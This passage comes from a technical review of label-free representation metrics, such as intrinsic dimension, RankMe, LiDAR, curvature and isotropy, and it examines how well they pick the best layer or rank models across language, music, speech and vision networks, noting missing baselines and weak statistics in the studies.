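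On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, computing the ID at all 32 layers took 10 seconds on average. RankMe took 27 seconds, validation loss 30, curvature 45, and the two gradient criteria 58 each. The time for validation loss includes training all 32 probes, so using FEPoID instead saved about 20 seconds per dataset. It did not reduce the labelling required, because the final probe still needed 9,000 labelled answers.

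### How much could be noise?

The tables have no error bars, and Wang and colleagues do not report repeating the training with different random seeds. With 8,000 answers, half of them correct, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.005 from the sampling of test answers alone. Comparing two probes on the same answers reduces this error, but a difference of 0.0003, as between FEPoID and validation loss on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, is still far too small to matter.

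Another of their experiments suggests that training the probes adds more noise. They trained logistic regressions on Llama 3.1 8B at the layer chosen by FEPoID and at the three layers on either side. On PsiLoQA, the chosen layer scored 0.8849, the next one 0.7920, and the two after that 0.8555 and 0.8726. The score probably depends partly on how well each regression happened to fit, since it's unlikely that one layer lost that much information and the next two recovered most of it. If the neural probes varied as much, a single comparison between two layers would be weak evidence that one is better.

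But the same experiment is also good evidence for FEPoID. Averaged over the five question-answering datasets, the layer it picked scored 0.838, while the six neighbouring layers scored between 0.802 and 0.826. Wang and colleagues also tried three ordinary text tasks: identifying the topic of a news story, identifying the type of thing a Wikipedia entry describes, and spotting sentences in which a random word had replaced a noun or verb. Over all eight tasks, FEPoID's layer was best or tied for best in five and within about 0.2 points of the best in the others. The choice of layer hardly mattered for news topics, where all seven scored between 0.9828 and 0.9837.

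### The missing comparison with a middle layer

Wang and colleagues devised FEPoID after seeing ID profiles from models and datasets like those they tested it on. They could see that the highest peak often came too late and that the first peak was close to the best layer. The question-answering results for these models therefore partly check whether the rule describes the curves it was based on.

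The other tests are more independent. A version of the abstract on the conference website mentions only two architectures and five datasets, so Wang and colleagues may have added the summaries and some of the models after settling on the rule. FEPoID also did well on these, although the researchers changed the window for Llama 3.2 1B, which has fewer layers.

Even so, the results don't show that the rule worked because of intrinsic dimension. FEPoID's main advantage over maximum ID is that it avoids the late layers, and a fixed middle layer would avoid them too. Doimo and colleagues found that the ID of Llama3 8B peaked near layer 16 of 32 on exam questions. If the first peak is in about the same place on these datasets, choosing that layer would give nearly the same results as choosing the middle layer.

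Wang and colleagues mention that earlier studies often used a fixed middle layer, and their comparison includes a detection method that computes its score from one. But neither their main results nor the appendix gives the accuracy of their probe at a fixed depth. They show that the best layer varied between datasets and models, so a metric could beat a fixed rule. To do that, the layer it picks would have to move in the same direction as the best layer when the dataset changes, and average accuracies can't show whether FEPoID's choice does.

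Their one test on images shows why such a baseline matters. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. With a window of 2 to 5 layers, FEPoID chose the next-to-last layer, which they present as evidence that the rule carries over to vision. But accuracy rose up to the last layer, so the usual default of using that layer would have done slightly better without any calculation.

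Since Wang and colleagues already trained a probe at every layer, they could add the missing baseline without further training by reporting the scores at 50 and 60% depth for every model and dataset, next to those of FEPoID and the oracle layer. They could also test the rule by choosing the layer for one dataset from another dataset's ID profile, measured in the same model. If the layers chosen this way were equally good, FEPoID would only be finding a good depth for the model, not adapting to the task.

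## Do the metrics pick good layers in music and speech models?

In music models, the layers that label-free metrics ranked first scored within about one percentage point of the oracle layer on average, closer than the middle layer did. But the researchers needed labelled results to choose a metric for each kind of task. In speech models, a metric that ranks good layers high for one task often ranks them low for another.

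### Twelve music models and fifteen tasks

Kanatas and colleagues tested 12 frozen music models with 12 to 48 layers:

- Five masked models, including MERT and MusicFM, learned to fill in hidden stretches of music.
- Five autoregressive models, three sizes of MusicGen and two of YuE, learned to produce music one audio token after another.
- Two contrastive models learned to give matching inputs similar vectors. LAION-CLAP matches recordings with captions, and Myna matches partly hidden versions of the same track.

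They computed the metrics on 10,000 clips of 15 seconds, each from a different track. For metrics that need one vector per clip, they used the last token in the autoregressive models and the mean in the others. To find the oracle layers, they trained a small neural network on every layer for 14 of the 15 tasks, which included recognising a song's key, tracking its beat and naming its genre. The remaining task needed no trained network because it compared the distances between vectors with people's judgements of which songs sound alike.

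The best depth depended on the task. In the masked models, tonal tasks (those about pitch, key and chords) peaked at about 30% depth, semantic tasks such as genre and mood at 53%, and beat tracking at 64%. In the autoregressive models, tonal tasks did best in the deepest layers and most others did best near the middle. In the contrastive models, tonal tasks peaked earlier than most others, which did best near the last layer.

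A metric such as ID or curvature ranks the layers the same way for every task, so in the masked models it can't find both the best layer for chords and the best one for beats.

### Which metrics follow accuracy

For each model and task, Kanatas and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a metric and accuracy across the layers. Intrinsic dimension (ID) did best on the non-tonal tasks, with a mean correlation of 0.76. The correlation was positive for every non-tonal group of tasks in all three types of model. In the larger autoregressive models, the correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.97, and ID peaked in the same band of layers as accuracy on semantic and rhythm tasks.

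These results bear on why some studies find the best layers at high ID and others at low ID. Pooling now looks like a weaker explanation, because ID correlated positively with accuracy under both mean and last-token pooling. The other explanation suggested earlier was that comparing vectors by distance favours low-ID layers, while trained probes don't. The song-similarity task counts somewhat against that, since it uses distances and still favoured high ID. But it isn't a direct test, because it measures agreement with listeners rather than whether neighbours share a class label.

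Layers with straighter paths tended to be better for beat tracking. The correlation between curvature and accuracy averaged −0.69 in the masked models and −0.68 in the autoregressive ones, and was negative in each of these models. A link between curvature and accuracy is more plausible for beat tracking than for sorting reviews, because rhythm depends on the order of events in time. But curvature also correlated negatively with accuracy on genre, instrument and similarity tasks, which have no obvious connection to how sharply the path turns from one moment to the next.

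The other metrics were less consistent. LiDAR correlated positively with accuracy in YuE and negatively in MusicGen, although both are autoregressive. Anisotropy's correlation also varied in sign, and effective rank had a weaker correlation than ID and curvature. Multiplying LiDAR by ID gave the highest mean correlation on semantic tasks, 0.78, but this was only slightly higher than ID's correlation on non-tonal tasks overall.

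### What happens when depth is controlled for

Some of these correlations could arise only because both curves change with depth. Kanatas and colleagues checked this with a partial rank correlation, which estimates how strongly two quantities agree once their shared relation to a third has been removed. With $m$ for the metric, $a$ for accuracy and $d$ for depth,

$$\rho_{ma\cdot d} = \frac{\rho_{ma} - \rho_{md}\,\rho_{ad}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{md}^2)(1-\rho_{ad}^2)}}$$

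Suppose a metric and accuracy both rise fairly steadily through the network, so that each has a correlation of 0.95 with depth and 0.90 with the other. The partial correlation controlling for depth is then $(0.90 - 0.9025)/0.0975 \approx -0.03$, so depth explains all of the apparent agreement.

Correlations between curves that rise or fall steadily are therefore the most at risk. Some correlations weakened or changed sign under this control. Kanatas and colleagues flag these in their chart, but they use the same symbol for correlations that were unstable across models, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that depth was the cause.

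A correlation that remains after controlling for depth may still come from depth. If a metric and accuracy both peak exactly in the middle and fall off evenly on either side, $\rho_{md}$ and $\rho_{ad}$ are both zero, so the control leaves $\rho_{ma}$ unchanged. ID in these models follows roughly this shape, so comparing the layer it picks directly with the middle layer is a better test than the partial correlation.

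### A metric for key and chords

Every standard metric failed on the tonal tasks, where the correlations were weak and differed in sign between models. Kanatas and colleagues suggest that the metrics describe the general shape of the vectors, or their stability under alterations, but not whether a probe can detect how the music changes when someone transposes it.

A song has one of 24 major or minor keys, and a layer can store that in a few coordinates. If the layer's vectors also vary in dozens of other ways, losing the key would hardly change its intrinsic dimension or effective rank. Invariance scores can even favour the wrong layers, because a layer whose vectors stay the same under pitch shifts scores well but has lost the key. Leaving pitch shifts out of the alterations for tonal tasks stops the score from penalising layers that keep the key, but doesn't reward them.

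They therefore built a measure around transposition, which they call pitch-transposition equivariance (PTE). A linear probe turns a clip's vector into 12 numbers $q_0, \dots, q_{11}$ that add up to 1, one for each key signature. The next step combines them into a single arrow in the plane, written as a complex number:

$$z(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{11} q_n(x)\, e^{-2\pi i \cdot 7n/12}$$

If someone transposes the clip up by $k$ semitones, the 12 numbers should all move along by $k$ places, wrapping around at the end. The arrow should then turn by a known angle:

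$$z(T_k x) = z(x)\, e^{-2\pi i \cdot 7k/12}$$

Here $T_k x$ is the transposed clip. The factor of 7 puts the keys in the order of the circle of fifths, where neighbouring keys share all but one of their notes. Moving up a fifth (seven semitones) turns the arrow by 30°, while moving up one semitone turns it by 210°.

At each layer, Kanatas and colleagues trained the probe to produce the correct turns, using 11 different transpositions. They split the 10,000 clips into separate sets for training, validation and testing. The score is

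$$\text{PTE} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

where $d$ is the root-mean-square distance between the observed turn and the correct one, with each turn drawn as a point on a circle of radius 1. Perfect turns score 1, and turns that are always off by 30° score 0.74. Random turns would score about 0.29, and a probe that ignored transposition completely would score 0.26, so values near 0.3 already mean that the layer has no usable information about pitch.

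PTE had a mean correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the tonal tasks. The correlation was highest for pitch (0.87) and key (0.83) and lower for chords (0.59 for the root note and 0.63 for three-note chords).

PTE needs no human labels, because the researchers know how far they transposed each clip. Unlike ID or entropy, it requires training a probe on every layer. The probe learns something close to the task itself, so a high correlation is less surprising. PTE also requires the user to know that the task is tonal.

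The same approach could work wherever a simple alteration changes the right answer in a known way. For example, speeding up a recording by 10% raises its tempo by 10%, so a similar probe could find layers that represent tempo. But no comparable alteration turns jazz into blues or a positive review into a negative one.

### How much accuracy the chosen layers lose

Kanatas and colleagues then used the metrics to choose layers. For each group of tasks, they used the metric that had matched accuracy best. They compared the results with those from fixed depths and from a learned weighted sum of all layers, whose weights are trained together with the probe. The table gives the mean gap to the oracle in percentage points.

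| Method | All models | Masked | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three top-ranked layers | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Best of the three top-ranked layers | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Top-ranked layer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Learned weighted sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle layer | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Last layer | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

This comparison with a middle layer was missing for language models. Overall, the top-ranked layer lost 1.1 points less than the middle layer. The difference was only 0.4 points in the masked models but 2.5 in the autoregressive models. Kanatas and colleagues explain that the good layers of the autoregressive models form a narrow band at a different depth in each model, so a fixed rule can easily miss it.

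The metrics may not have helped in the two contrastive models. If the averages in the table weight every model equally, they imply that the top-ranked layer lost about 2 points in those models and the last layer lost only about 1. Both figures are approximate because of rounding.

The advantage over the middle layer is also somewhat optimistic, because Kanatas and colleagues chose the metric for each group of tasks after seeing the results for the same models and tasks, while the middle layer was not chosen using those results. A fairer comparison would use a depth chosen in the same way as the metrics, such as 30% for tonal tasks, 53% for semantic tasks and 64% for rhythm in the masked models. Kanatas and colleagues describe these depths as too coarse to find the best layer for each model and task, but they don't report how much accuracy such a rule would lose. Another check, which would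 need no new experiments, would be to choose the metrics using 11 of the models, apply them to the twelfth, and repeat for each model in turn.

Picking the best of three layers requires labels, because three probes have to be trained and compared on labelled examples. It also gives the method three attempts, while the middle layer gets one. The best of three layers can't score lower than any one of them on the same test, so part of the improvement from 1.0 to 0.4 points would occur with any three reasonable layers. The comparison doesn't include the matching baseline, which would be the best of three fixed depths.

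Averaging the vectors of the three top-ranked layers avoids this problem, because it needs only one probe and no further choice. It did slightly better still, and in 41% of cases it equalled or beat the best single layer. Averaging all the layers lost 2.0 points, so the choice of layers matters. But averaging three neighbouring layers around the middle might also do well, and the comparison doesn't include that either.

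The metrics were most useful when training data was scarce. On tasks with fewer than 1,000 training clips, the top-ranked layer lost 1.8 points, the middle layer 2.9, the learned weighted sum 5.6 and the last layer 8.8. With at least 6,000 clips, the weighted sum lost 0.5 points and the top-ranked layer lost 0.7.

Kanatas and colleagues found that the metrics' layer profiles kept much the same shape on other music collections. Intrinsic dimension and curvature therefore seem to reflect the model more than the music, so they can beat a fixed depth only when the best depth differs between models. They also did not reliably show which of the 12 models had better features.

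### In speech, the direction depends on the task

In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) computed entropy, curvature and an InfoNCE score at every layer of several speech models trained without transcripts, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec. They used 2,620 recordings of people reading aloud, then trained linear probes to recognise phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), voice pitch and speaker identity. The table gives the correlations between two of these metrics and probe performance across layers.

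| Task | Entropy | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Speaker identity | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Phonemes | −0.46 | −0.57 |

The layers with the straightest paths were better for recognising phonemes but worse for recognising who was speaking. In music, straighter layers were better for beat tracking. Choosing between the highest and lowest value of the metric here therefore requires knowing something about the task.

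Depth could explain much of this pattern. In most of the models, entropy falls a little from the first layers to the last and curvature falls more clearly. Pitch and speaker information also fade with depth, while phoneme accuracy peaks in the middle, around layers 7 and 8 of 12 in WavLM and HuBERT. Any quantity that declines through the network would correlate positively with performance on the pitch and speaker tasks.

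The negative correlation for phonemes is also a poor guide to choosing a layer. In the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model, entropy collapses starting at layer 11 of 12, so choosing the layer with the lowest entropy would mean using one of the final layers, where the vectors also become much more sensitive to noise and other distortions. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that phoneme accuracy in this model was highest in the late middle layers.

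Two other results from Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suggest that straightness is not in itself a sign of quality. An untrained HuBERT had average angles of about 66° at every layer, and training quickly raised them to about 81° before the deeper layers straightened again. They also compared versions of data2vec fine-tuned for speech recognition on 10 minutes, 100 hours and 960 hours of transcribed speech. Fine-tuning on more speech made the paths in the last few layers less straight, even though it adapted those layers to a task that depends on phonemes.

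In *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that effective rank can't show which layer to use. They compared layers 0, 3, 6 and 9 on four speech tasks. Layer 6 was best for phonemes and layer 3 for identifying speakers, even though layers 6 and 9 both had a higher effective rank than layer 3. Effective rank did follow accuracy when they held the layer fixed and compared differently trained versions of a model.

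The best depth also varies among other speech tasks. Liang, Cumlin and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of Layers from Self-supervised Learning Models*, predicted how listeners would rate the quality of a recording, and early layers did at least as well as the last one. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* found that the best layers for the meaning of speech were late in the network, where ID was high. The layer with the highest ID would therefore suit a user who wants the meaning, but probably not one who wants to measure sound quality.

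### Conflicting results on isotropy

Isotropy, the opposite of anisotropy, is the degree to which vectors vary equally in all directions. Speech researchers often measure it with IsoScore, which runs from 0, when all the variance lies along one direction, to 1, when every direction has the same share. The usual definition involves several steps, but it simplifies to a rescaled participation ratio:

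$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{PR} - 1}{D - 1}$$

PR is the participation ratio of the vectors after subtracting their mean, and $D$ is their width. For vectors of width 768, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a soft count of about 139 directions.

Mohamed and colleagues computed IsoScore for every layer of six speech models, and no layer scored above 0.18. In HuBERT and WavLM, layers with higher scores were better for recognising phonemes and worse for recognising speakers. The other four models showed no significant correlation for either task. IsoScore also didn't distinguish the trained models from an untrained HuBERT, which had similar scores.

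A related measure, the isotropy of the average vectors for each of 39 phonemes, did much better. Its rank correlation with phoneme accuracy was 0.94 over all models and layers, including the untrained ones, and 0.69 to 0.90 within each trained model. This makes sense because phonemes are easier to separate when their average vectors lie in many different directions. But computing the averages requires phoneme labels, and with those labels one could train a probe instead.

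*Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings* (Abdullah and Klakow, 2023) found a correlation of 0.89 between a network's IsoScore and its ability to tell spoken words apart, but it compared whole networks with different designs and training methods, not the layers of one network. Some of the networks were untrained and had almost no isotropy, while others were trained specifically to push different words apart. That kind of training should raise both isotropy and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't help with choosing a layer, although it seems to contradict the mixed results for individual vectors.

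In *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) averaged normalised versions of isotropy and the participation ratio for each layer and chose the layer with the highest average. In speech recognition for languages with little training data, the chosen layer beat the last layer in 11 of 12 settings. It lowered the share of wrong characters by a relative 17.0% on average, which would, for example, reduce a 30% error rate to 24.9%. *Listening at the Right Layer* (2026) also reports an improvement in 11 of 12 settings, probably from the same experiments.

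The participation ratio adds nothing to this rule if IsoScore is the measure of isotropy, because the two rank a model's layers identically. The last layer is also a weak baseline. When Batra and colleagues tested seven audio models on speech, music and other sounds, the last layer scored 24 to 38 points below an earlier one in the worst cases. In models like the smaller wav2vec 2.0, where the vectors lose most of their spread near the end, any rule that prefers a wide spread will avoid the worst layers. Comparing the rule with the middle layer would show whether it does more than avoid those layers.

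Batra and colleagues also report exceptions where low isotropy was useful in models trained to predict discrete sound units or distinguish speakers. They explain that such training can concentrate the variance in a few directions, which helps when the new task's classes differ along those directions. This is a plausible reason for the conflicting results, but checking whether the directions match would require labels.

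### When the choice hardly matters, and when it changes

Some audio models work about equally well from any layer. For *VocSim*, Basha, Zai and colleagues (2026) collected about 125,000 short recordings of speech, animal calls and other sounds, and checked how often a recording's nearest neighbour had the same label. They tried all 32 encoder layers of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Performance was stable across layers, and the choice of layer didn't drastically change the ranking of the models they compared, so they used the last one. Reducing the vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA raised the score on the public datasets from 61.5% to 66.8%.

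Whisper's design may explain this stability. Its encoder passes the output of its last layer to a separate decoder, which writes the transcript, so that layer has to keep whatever the decoder needs but doesn't have to make the prediction itself. On a model like this, even a perfect layer-selection metric could improve results very little.

In other models, the best layer moves when the recording conditions change. Hurt and Yang (2026), in *Which Layer to Trust?*, trained detectors for computer-generated singing on every layer of two frozen speech models. On clean audio, the best layer was 10 of 19 in XEUS and 9 of 24 in XLS-R. When they added the echo of real rooms, layers 10 to 19 of XEUS became about equally good, while the best layers of XLS-R moved down to 6 and 7. The best layer also depended on the type of fake. With background noise, layer 10 of XEUS was the best or close to it for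 most fakes, but layer 8 was better by 2.2 to 3.5 points for those from one commercial synthesizer.

Labelled examples didn't solve this problem. Hurt and Yang also picked the layer with the lowest error on a separate set of labelled recordings, made with the same synthesis methods as the training data. On fakes made with new methods, that layer's error rate was higher than the best layer's by 2.3 points in XEUS and 4.1 in XLS-R. Ten of the layers in XEUS had error rates between 1.23 and 1.65% on the labelled set, but between 7.5 and 15.1% on the new fakes. A label-free metric could in principle do better, because it can be recomputed on unlabelled recordings from the new setting, but Hurt and Yang didn't test any.

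## Can these metrics tell which of several models has better features?

Label-free metrics can often rank training runs of a single network design, but they are unreliable for networks that differ in design or training. In vision models, a low intrinsic dimension (ID) at the last layer is the most consistent sign of good features. In music models, label-free metrics correlate positively with quality for some types of model and negatively for others. In one recent experiment, most metrics improved while a network was losing information it had already learned.

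### Why raw values don't compare

Effective rank can't exceed the width of the vectors, so wider networks tend to score higher. Suppose the variance along successive directions falls off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in two networks. The effective rank is about 805 for a width of 1,024 and about 3,140 for a width of 4,096. Mordacq and colleagues also saw this effect in DINOv3, a family of image models. The 7-billion-parameter version had a very different effective rank from a smaller version, though their ImageNet accuracies were similar, at 88.4% and 87.2%. Dividing by the width corrects most of the effect. In the first example, the effective rank is 79% of the width in the narrow network and 77% in the wide one.

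The training objective also affects the scores. *Vision Learners Meet Web Image-Text Pairs* (2023) compares the effective rank of several image models and treats the high value of its own model, MUG, as evidence of better features. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, had a lower effective rank than MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden patches, but that difference may only reflect their training objectives.

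The choice of test images can also favour one model, because a network trained on ImageNet photographs may arrange them quite differently from a network that has never seen them. The pooling rule often differs too, since researchers usually take the vector of a special summary token from a vision transformer but average over image positions in a convolutional network.

### The first score: ID at the last layer

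Ansuini and colleagues found early evidence that ID can help compare models. They measured 14 image classifiers of different architectures and depths, and those with a lower ID at the last hidden layer were more accurate on new ImageNet photographs.

This test was narrow because it used the same 1,000 categories that all the networks had learned to recognise. A classifier that packs each category into a small, simple cluster will have a low ID and a high accuracy on those categories, but its features may not suit other tasks. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) later tested 64 ResNets, the type of network that made up much of the 2019 sample. ID had a rank correlation of −0.45 with accuracy on ImageNet but only −0.06 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

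### α-ReQ: how fast the variance falls off

Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, sorted the variances $\lambda_i$ of a network's features from largest to smallest and found that they often follow a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first when $\alpha = 1$, and a hundredth when $\alpha = 2$. Ghosh and colleagues varied the training objective (supervised and three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels), the architecture and the task. They report that, under mild conditions, features were better the closer $\alpha$ was to 1. In the same year, *α-ReQ*, by Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, proposed the exponent as a replacement for training probes that takes less compute.

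The score has done badly in later tests. Arputharaj and colleagues found that among models with $\alpha$ below 1, accuracy on three datasets fell as $\alpha$ rose towards its supposed ideal. When Garrido and colleagues used α-ReQ to choose a learning rate for one training method, the chosen network had 36.2% accuracy, while the best had 59.7%. The score also depends on which part of the spectrum the user fits, and the power law doesn't hold when a network leaves many directions unused.

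### RankMe: runs of one method

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models trained with five self-supervised methods. All five teach a network to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same image. The networks had the same ResNet-50 design, so width could not affect the comparison. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the weights of the different parts of the loss.

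They computed the score on the output of the projector, a small network added on top of the main one for training and discarded afterwards. Within each method, runs with a higher rank generally had more accurate probes, both on ImageNet and on other datasets. Choosing the run with the highest rank lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average, compared with choosing by labelled ImageNet accuracy. For one setting of the method SimCLR, choosing by rank gave a higher average accuracy on the other datasets, 56.4% against 54.7%.

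A higher rank did not always mean better features. On photographs of cars, the best run of VICReg, a method that explicitly discourages overlap between the coordinates of a vector, did not have the highest rank. Some runs with the maximum possible rank were poor. The test was also easier for RankMe because Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied several settings that directly change the rank. A setting that harms the features without reducing their spread would be a harder test.

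The original form of RankMe is also difficult to apply to downloaded models, because public releases usually leave out the projector. Most later comparisons compute it on the main network's output instead.

### LiDAR: discounting the wrong kind of spread

Thilak and colleagues compared LiDAR with RankMe on runs of five self-supervised methods. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well each metric agreed with probe accuracy. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of runs that a metric ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, so a $\tau$ of 0.82 means that 91% of pairs are in the right order.

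| Method and how the settings varied | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, systematic changes | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random combinations | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| data2vec, systematic changes | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR, systematic changes | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 passes through the data | 0.21 | 0.81 |

I-JEPA and data2vec learn to predict the vectors of an input's hidden parts from its visible parts. LiDAR's advantage over RankMe was largest where RankMe was weakest. On VICReg, RankMe's agreement with accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.21 during training, while LiDAR's rose from 0.53 to 0.81. VICReg's loss directly rewards spread, so late in training a wide spread may be weak evidence of what the features contain.

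As with choosing a layer, a metric's high correlation with accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will select a good model. Among I-JEPA models trained with random settings, a version of RankMe computed on altered images had the highest correlation, 0.90, but the model it selected had only 53.4% accuracy. LiDAR selected a model with 61.2% or 66.9% accuracy, depending on which of I-JEPA's two copies of the network it used. The best model had 69.0% accuracy.

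LiDAR's correlation turned negative when Thilak and colleagues computed it on VICReg's wide projector outputs. They also warn against using LiDAR to compare training methods, because each method alters its inputs differently, and a network can look stable only because its method uses mild alterations.

### IdEst: choose the lowest intrinsic dimension

IdEst, the score of Mordacq and colleagues, estimates the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's features from the growth of a minimum spanning tree on up to 50,000 inputs. Their rule is to choose the model with the lowest score.

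They base the rule on a theorem by Konz and Mazurowski. For a network that fits all its training examples, with $N$ examples and features of intrinsic dimension $d$, the expected loss on new inputs is

$$\mathcal{L} = O\big(K N^{-1/d}\big)$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the loss can change. The idea is that a new input's vector will usually have a training vector nearby, and the typical distance between them shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. When $d$ is high, extra examples therefore reduce this distance only slowly.

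The theorem gives only weak support for ranking models. It limits how large the loss can be, but only up to an unknown constant, so a model with a higher ID can still have a lower loss. It also requires the classifier to fit every training example, which linear probes on large datasets rarely do. This requirement is important because it excludes networks that give every image the same vector, since no classifier can fit examples with identical vectors and different labels. Such a network has an ID of zero, the lowest possible, so the rule of choosing the lowest ID would select it.

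Mordacq and colleagues computed IdEst for 33 public vision models of various architectures and sizes, trained with 14 different methods. On ImageNet, its rank correlation with probe accuracy was −0.74, meaning that models with lower IdEst tended to be more accurate. RankMe's correlation was 0.49. IdEst ranked about 78% of model pairs correctly, and RankMe about 70%. IdEst computed on ImageNet also correlated strongly with accuracy on photographs of plants and animals, so it seems to capture more than how well a model handles one dataset. The clearest exceptions were models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP.

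They then trained their own networks and used each metric to choose from all the settings they had tried. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy (%) of the run chosen with each metric.

| Training method | Worst run | Best run | α-ReQ | RankMe | LiDAR | IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| DINO, small transformer | 48.4 | 69.1 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
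| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| I-JEPA, transformer | 49.0 | 66.5 | 49.0 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

The average gap between the selected run and the best run is 2.0 points for IdEst, 2.8 for RankMe, 3.0 for LiDAR and 12.3 for α-ReQ. Four choices are too few to separate the first three, but α-ReQ is clearly worse. Selecting by IdEst could also give poor results when only one setting varied. For example, among runs that differed only in VICReg's learning rate, the run selected by IdEst had 62.3% accuracy, close to the worst run's 62.2%, while the one selected by RankMe had 66.5%.

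IdEst took 2.1 minutes for a ResNet-50, compared with 64.5 minutes for a linear probe trained on ImageNet. The time difference would be smaller with a probe that can be solved directly, without repeated passes through the images.

Ranking the public models by size is a baseline that takes less compute than estimating ID. Within DINOv2, for example, accuracy rose from 80.4% in the smallest version to 86.2% in the largest. If ID also falls as models get larger, size alone could explain part of the −0.74 correlation.

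### How low ID and high rank can go together

IdEst ranks models higher when their features have a low dimension and RankMe when they have a high one, yet both correlate with accuracy in the same models. This is possible because a winding curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can still extend in many linear directions.

Bending a curve into a new direction can make its points easier for a linear probe to separate. For example, suppose three inputs lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. No single cut separates the classes. If a network maps each position $x$ to $(x, x^2)$, the points become $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. The curve still has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it now spreads in two directions.

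Mordacq and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension fell during a DINO training run while effective rank and accuracy rose. They suggest that good features compress the inputs onto a low-dimensional surface and spread that surface over many directions. The run fits this idea, but quantities that change steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

The preference for low ID is also consistent with the evidence that useful layers in language models have a high ID. Mordacq and colleagues compared the last layers of different vision models, while the language results come from comparing layers within one model. A network's ID can reach a high peak in the middle layers and be low in the last layer, as it did in most of the image classifiers in the 2019 study.

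### What 260 vision models show

Arputharaj and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, with 260 vision models and six main datasets. They fitted a linear classifier to each model's last layer by solving for its weights directly. Because many of the models are closely related, they grouped those with the same basic architecture, width and objective when estimating statistical significance.

The table gives the rank correlation between ID, estimated with TwoNN, and accuracy.

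| Dataset | All models | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Flowers | −0.76 | −0.88 | −0.66 |
| Food | −0.37 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| Places | −0.18 | −0.52 | −0.11 |
| Satellite images | −0.21 | 0.28 | −0.19 |

Intrinsic dimension was the only metric with a significant correlation on every dataset when all the models were included. The correlation remained significant on five of the six datasets after controlling for the number of parameters, so model size doesn't fully explain it. Replacing the linear classifier with nearest-neighbour search hardly changed the correlations.

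But the averages hide large differences. For satellite images, the correlation with ID was significant in only one of the four architectures and in neither training group. Among self-supervised models, it had the opposite sign, though it wasn't significant. ID seems to work best for recognising distinct objects, and there is little reason to rely on it for classifying land use.

RankMe had only weak to moderate correlations across all the models. Within each architecture, it looked much better, with a significant positive correlation in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. However, dividing RankMe by the width of the vectors removed most of this success, as the CIFAR-100 results show.

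| | ConvNeXT | RegNet | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| RankMe divided by width | 0.27 | −0.54 | −0.42 | 0.11 |

The corrected score had a significant positive correlation in one of the 24 combinations and a significant negative correlation in eight. RankMe may therefore have worked largely because wider networks tend to be larger and because a probe on wider vectors has more weights to adjust. Dividing by width may overcorrect, so a clearer test would be whether RankMe ranks the models better than width alone does.

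Another score in the study, Self-Cluster, measures how far a model's vectors crowd together once they all have length 1. With many more inputs than dimensions, it reduces to a rescaled participation ratio:

$$\text{Self-Cluster} \approx \frac{1/\text{PR} - 1/D}{1 - 1/D}$$

PR is the participation ratio computed without subtracting the mean, and $D$ is the width. In self-supervised models, lower scores went with higher accuracy, with correlations of −0.63 to −0.91 on five datasets. The score was useless for supervised models, where many transformers were accurate despite scoring near 1, the value for complete collapse. A large offset shared by all the vectors could produce such scores without reducing a probe's accuracy.

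### Music models: the relation changes sign

Kanatas and colleagues tested this outside vision, on 12 music models. They compared each model at its best layer for each task, so that a poor last layer would not count against it. Across the 12 models, effective rank mostly tracked the width of the vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Its rank correlation with the quality of the features was 0.02.

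Among the five masked models, effective rank and ID both had a correlation of 0.70 with quality on tasks that use one vector per clip. Among the five autoregressive models, the correlation was −0.47. Both figures are weak evidence on their own, because two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.70 or stronger, positive or negative, about 23% of the time.

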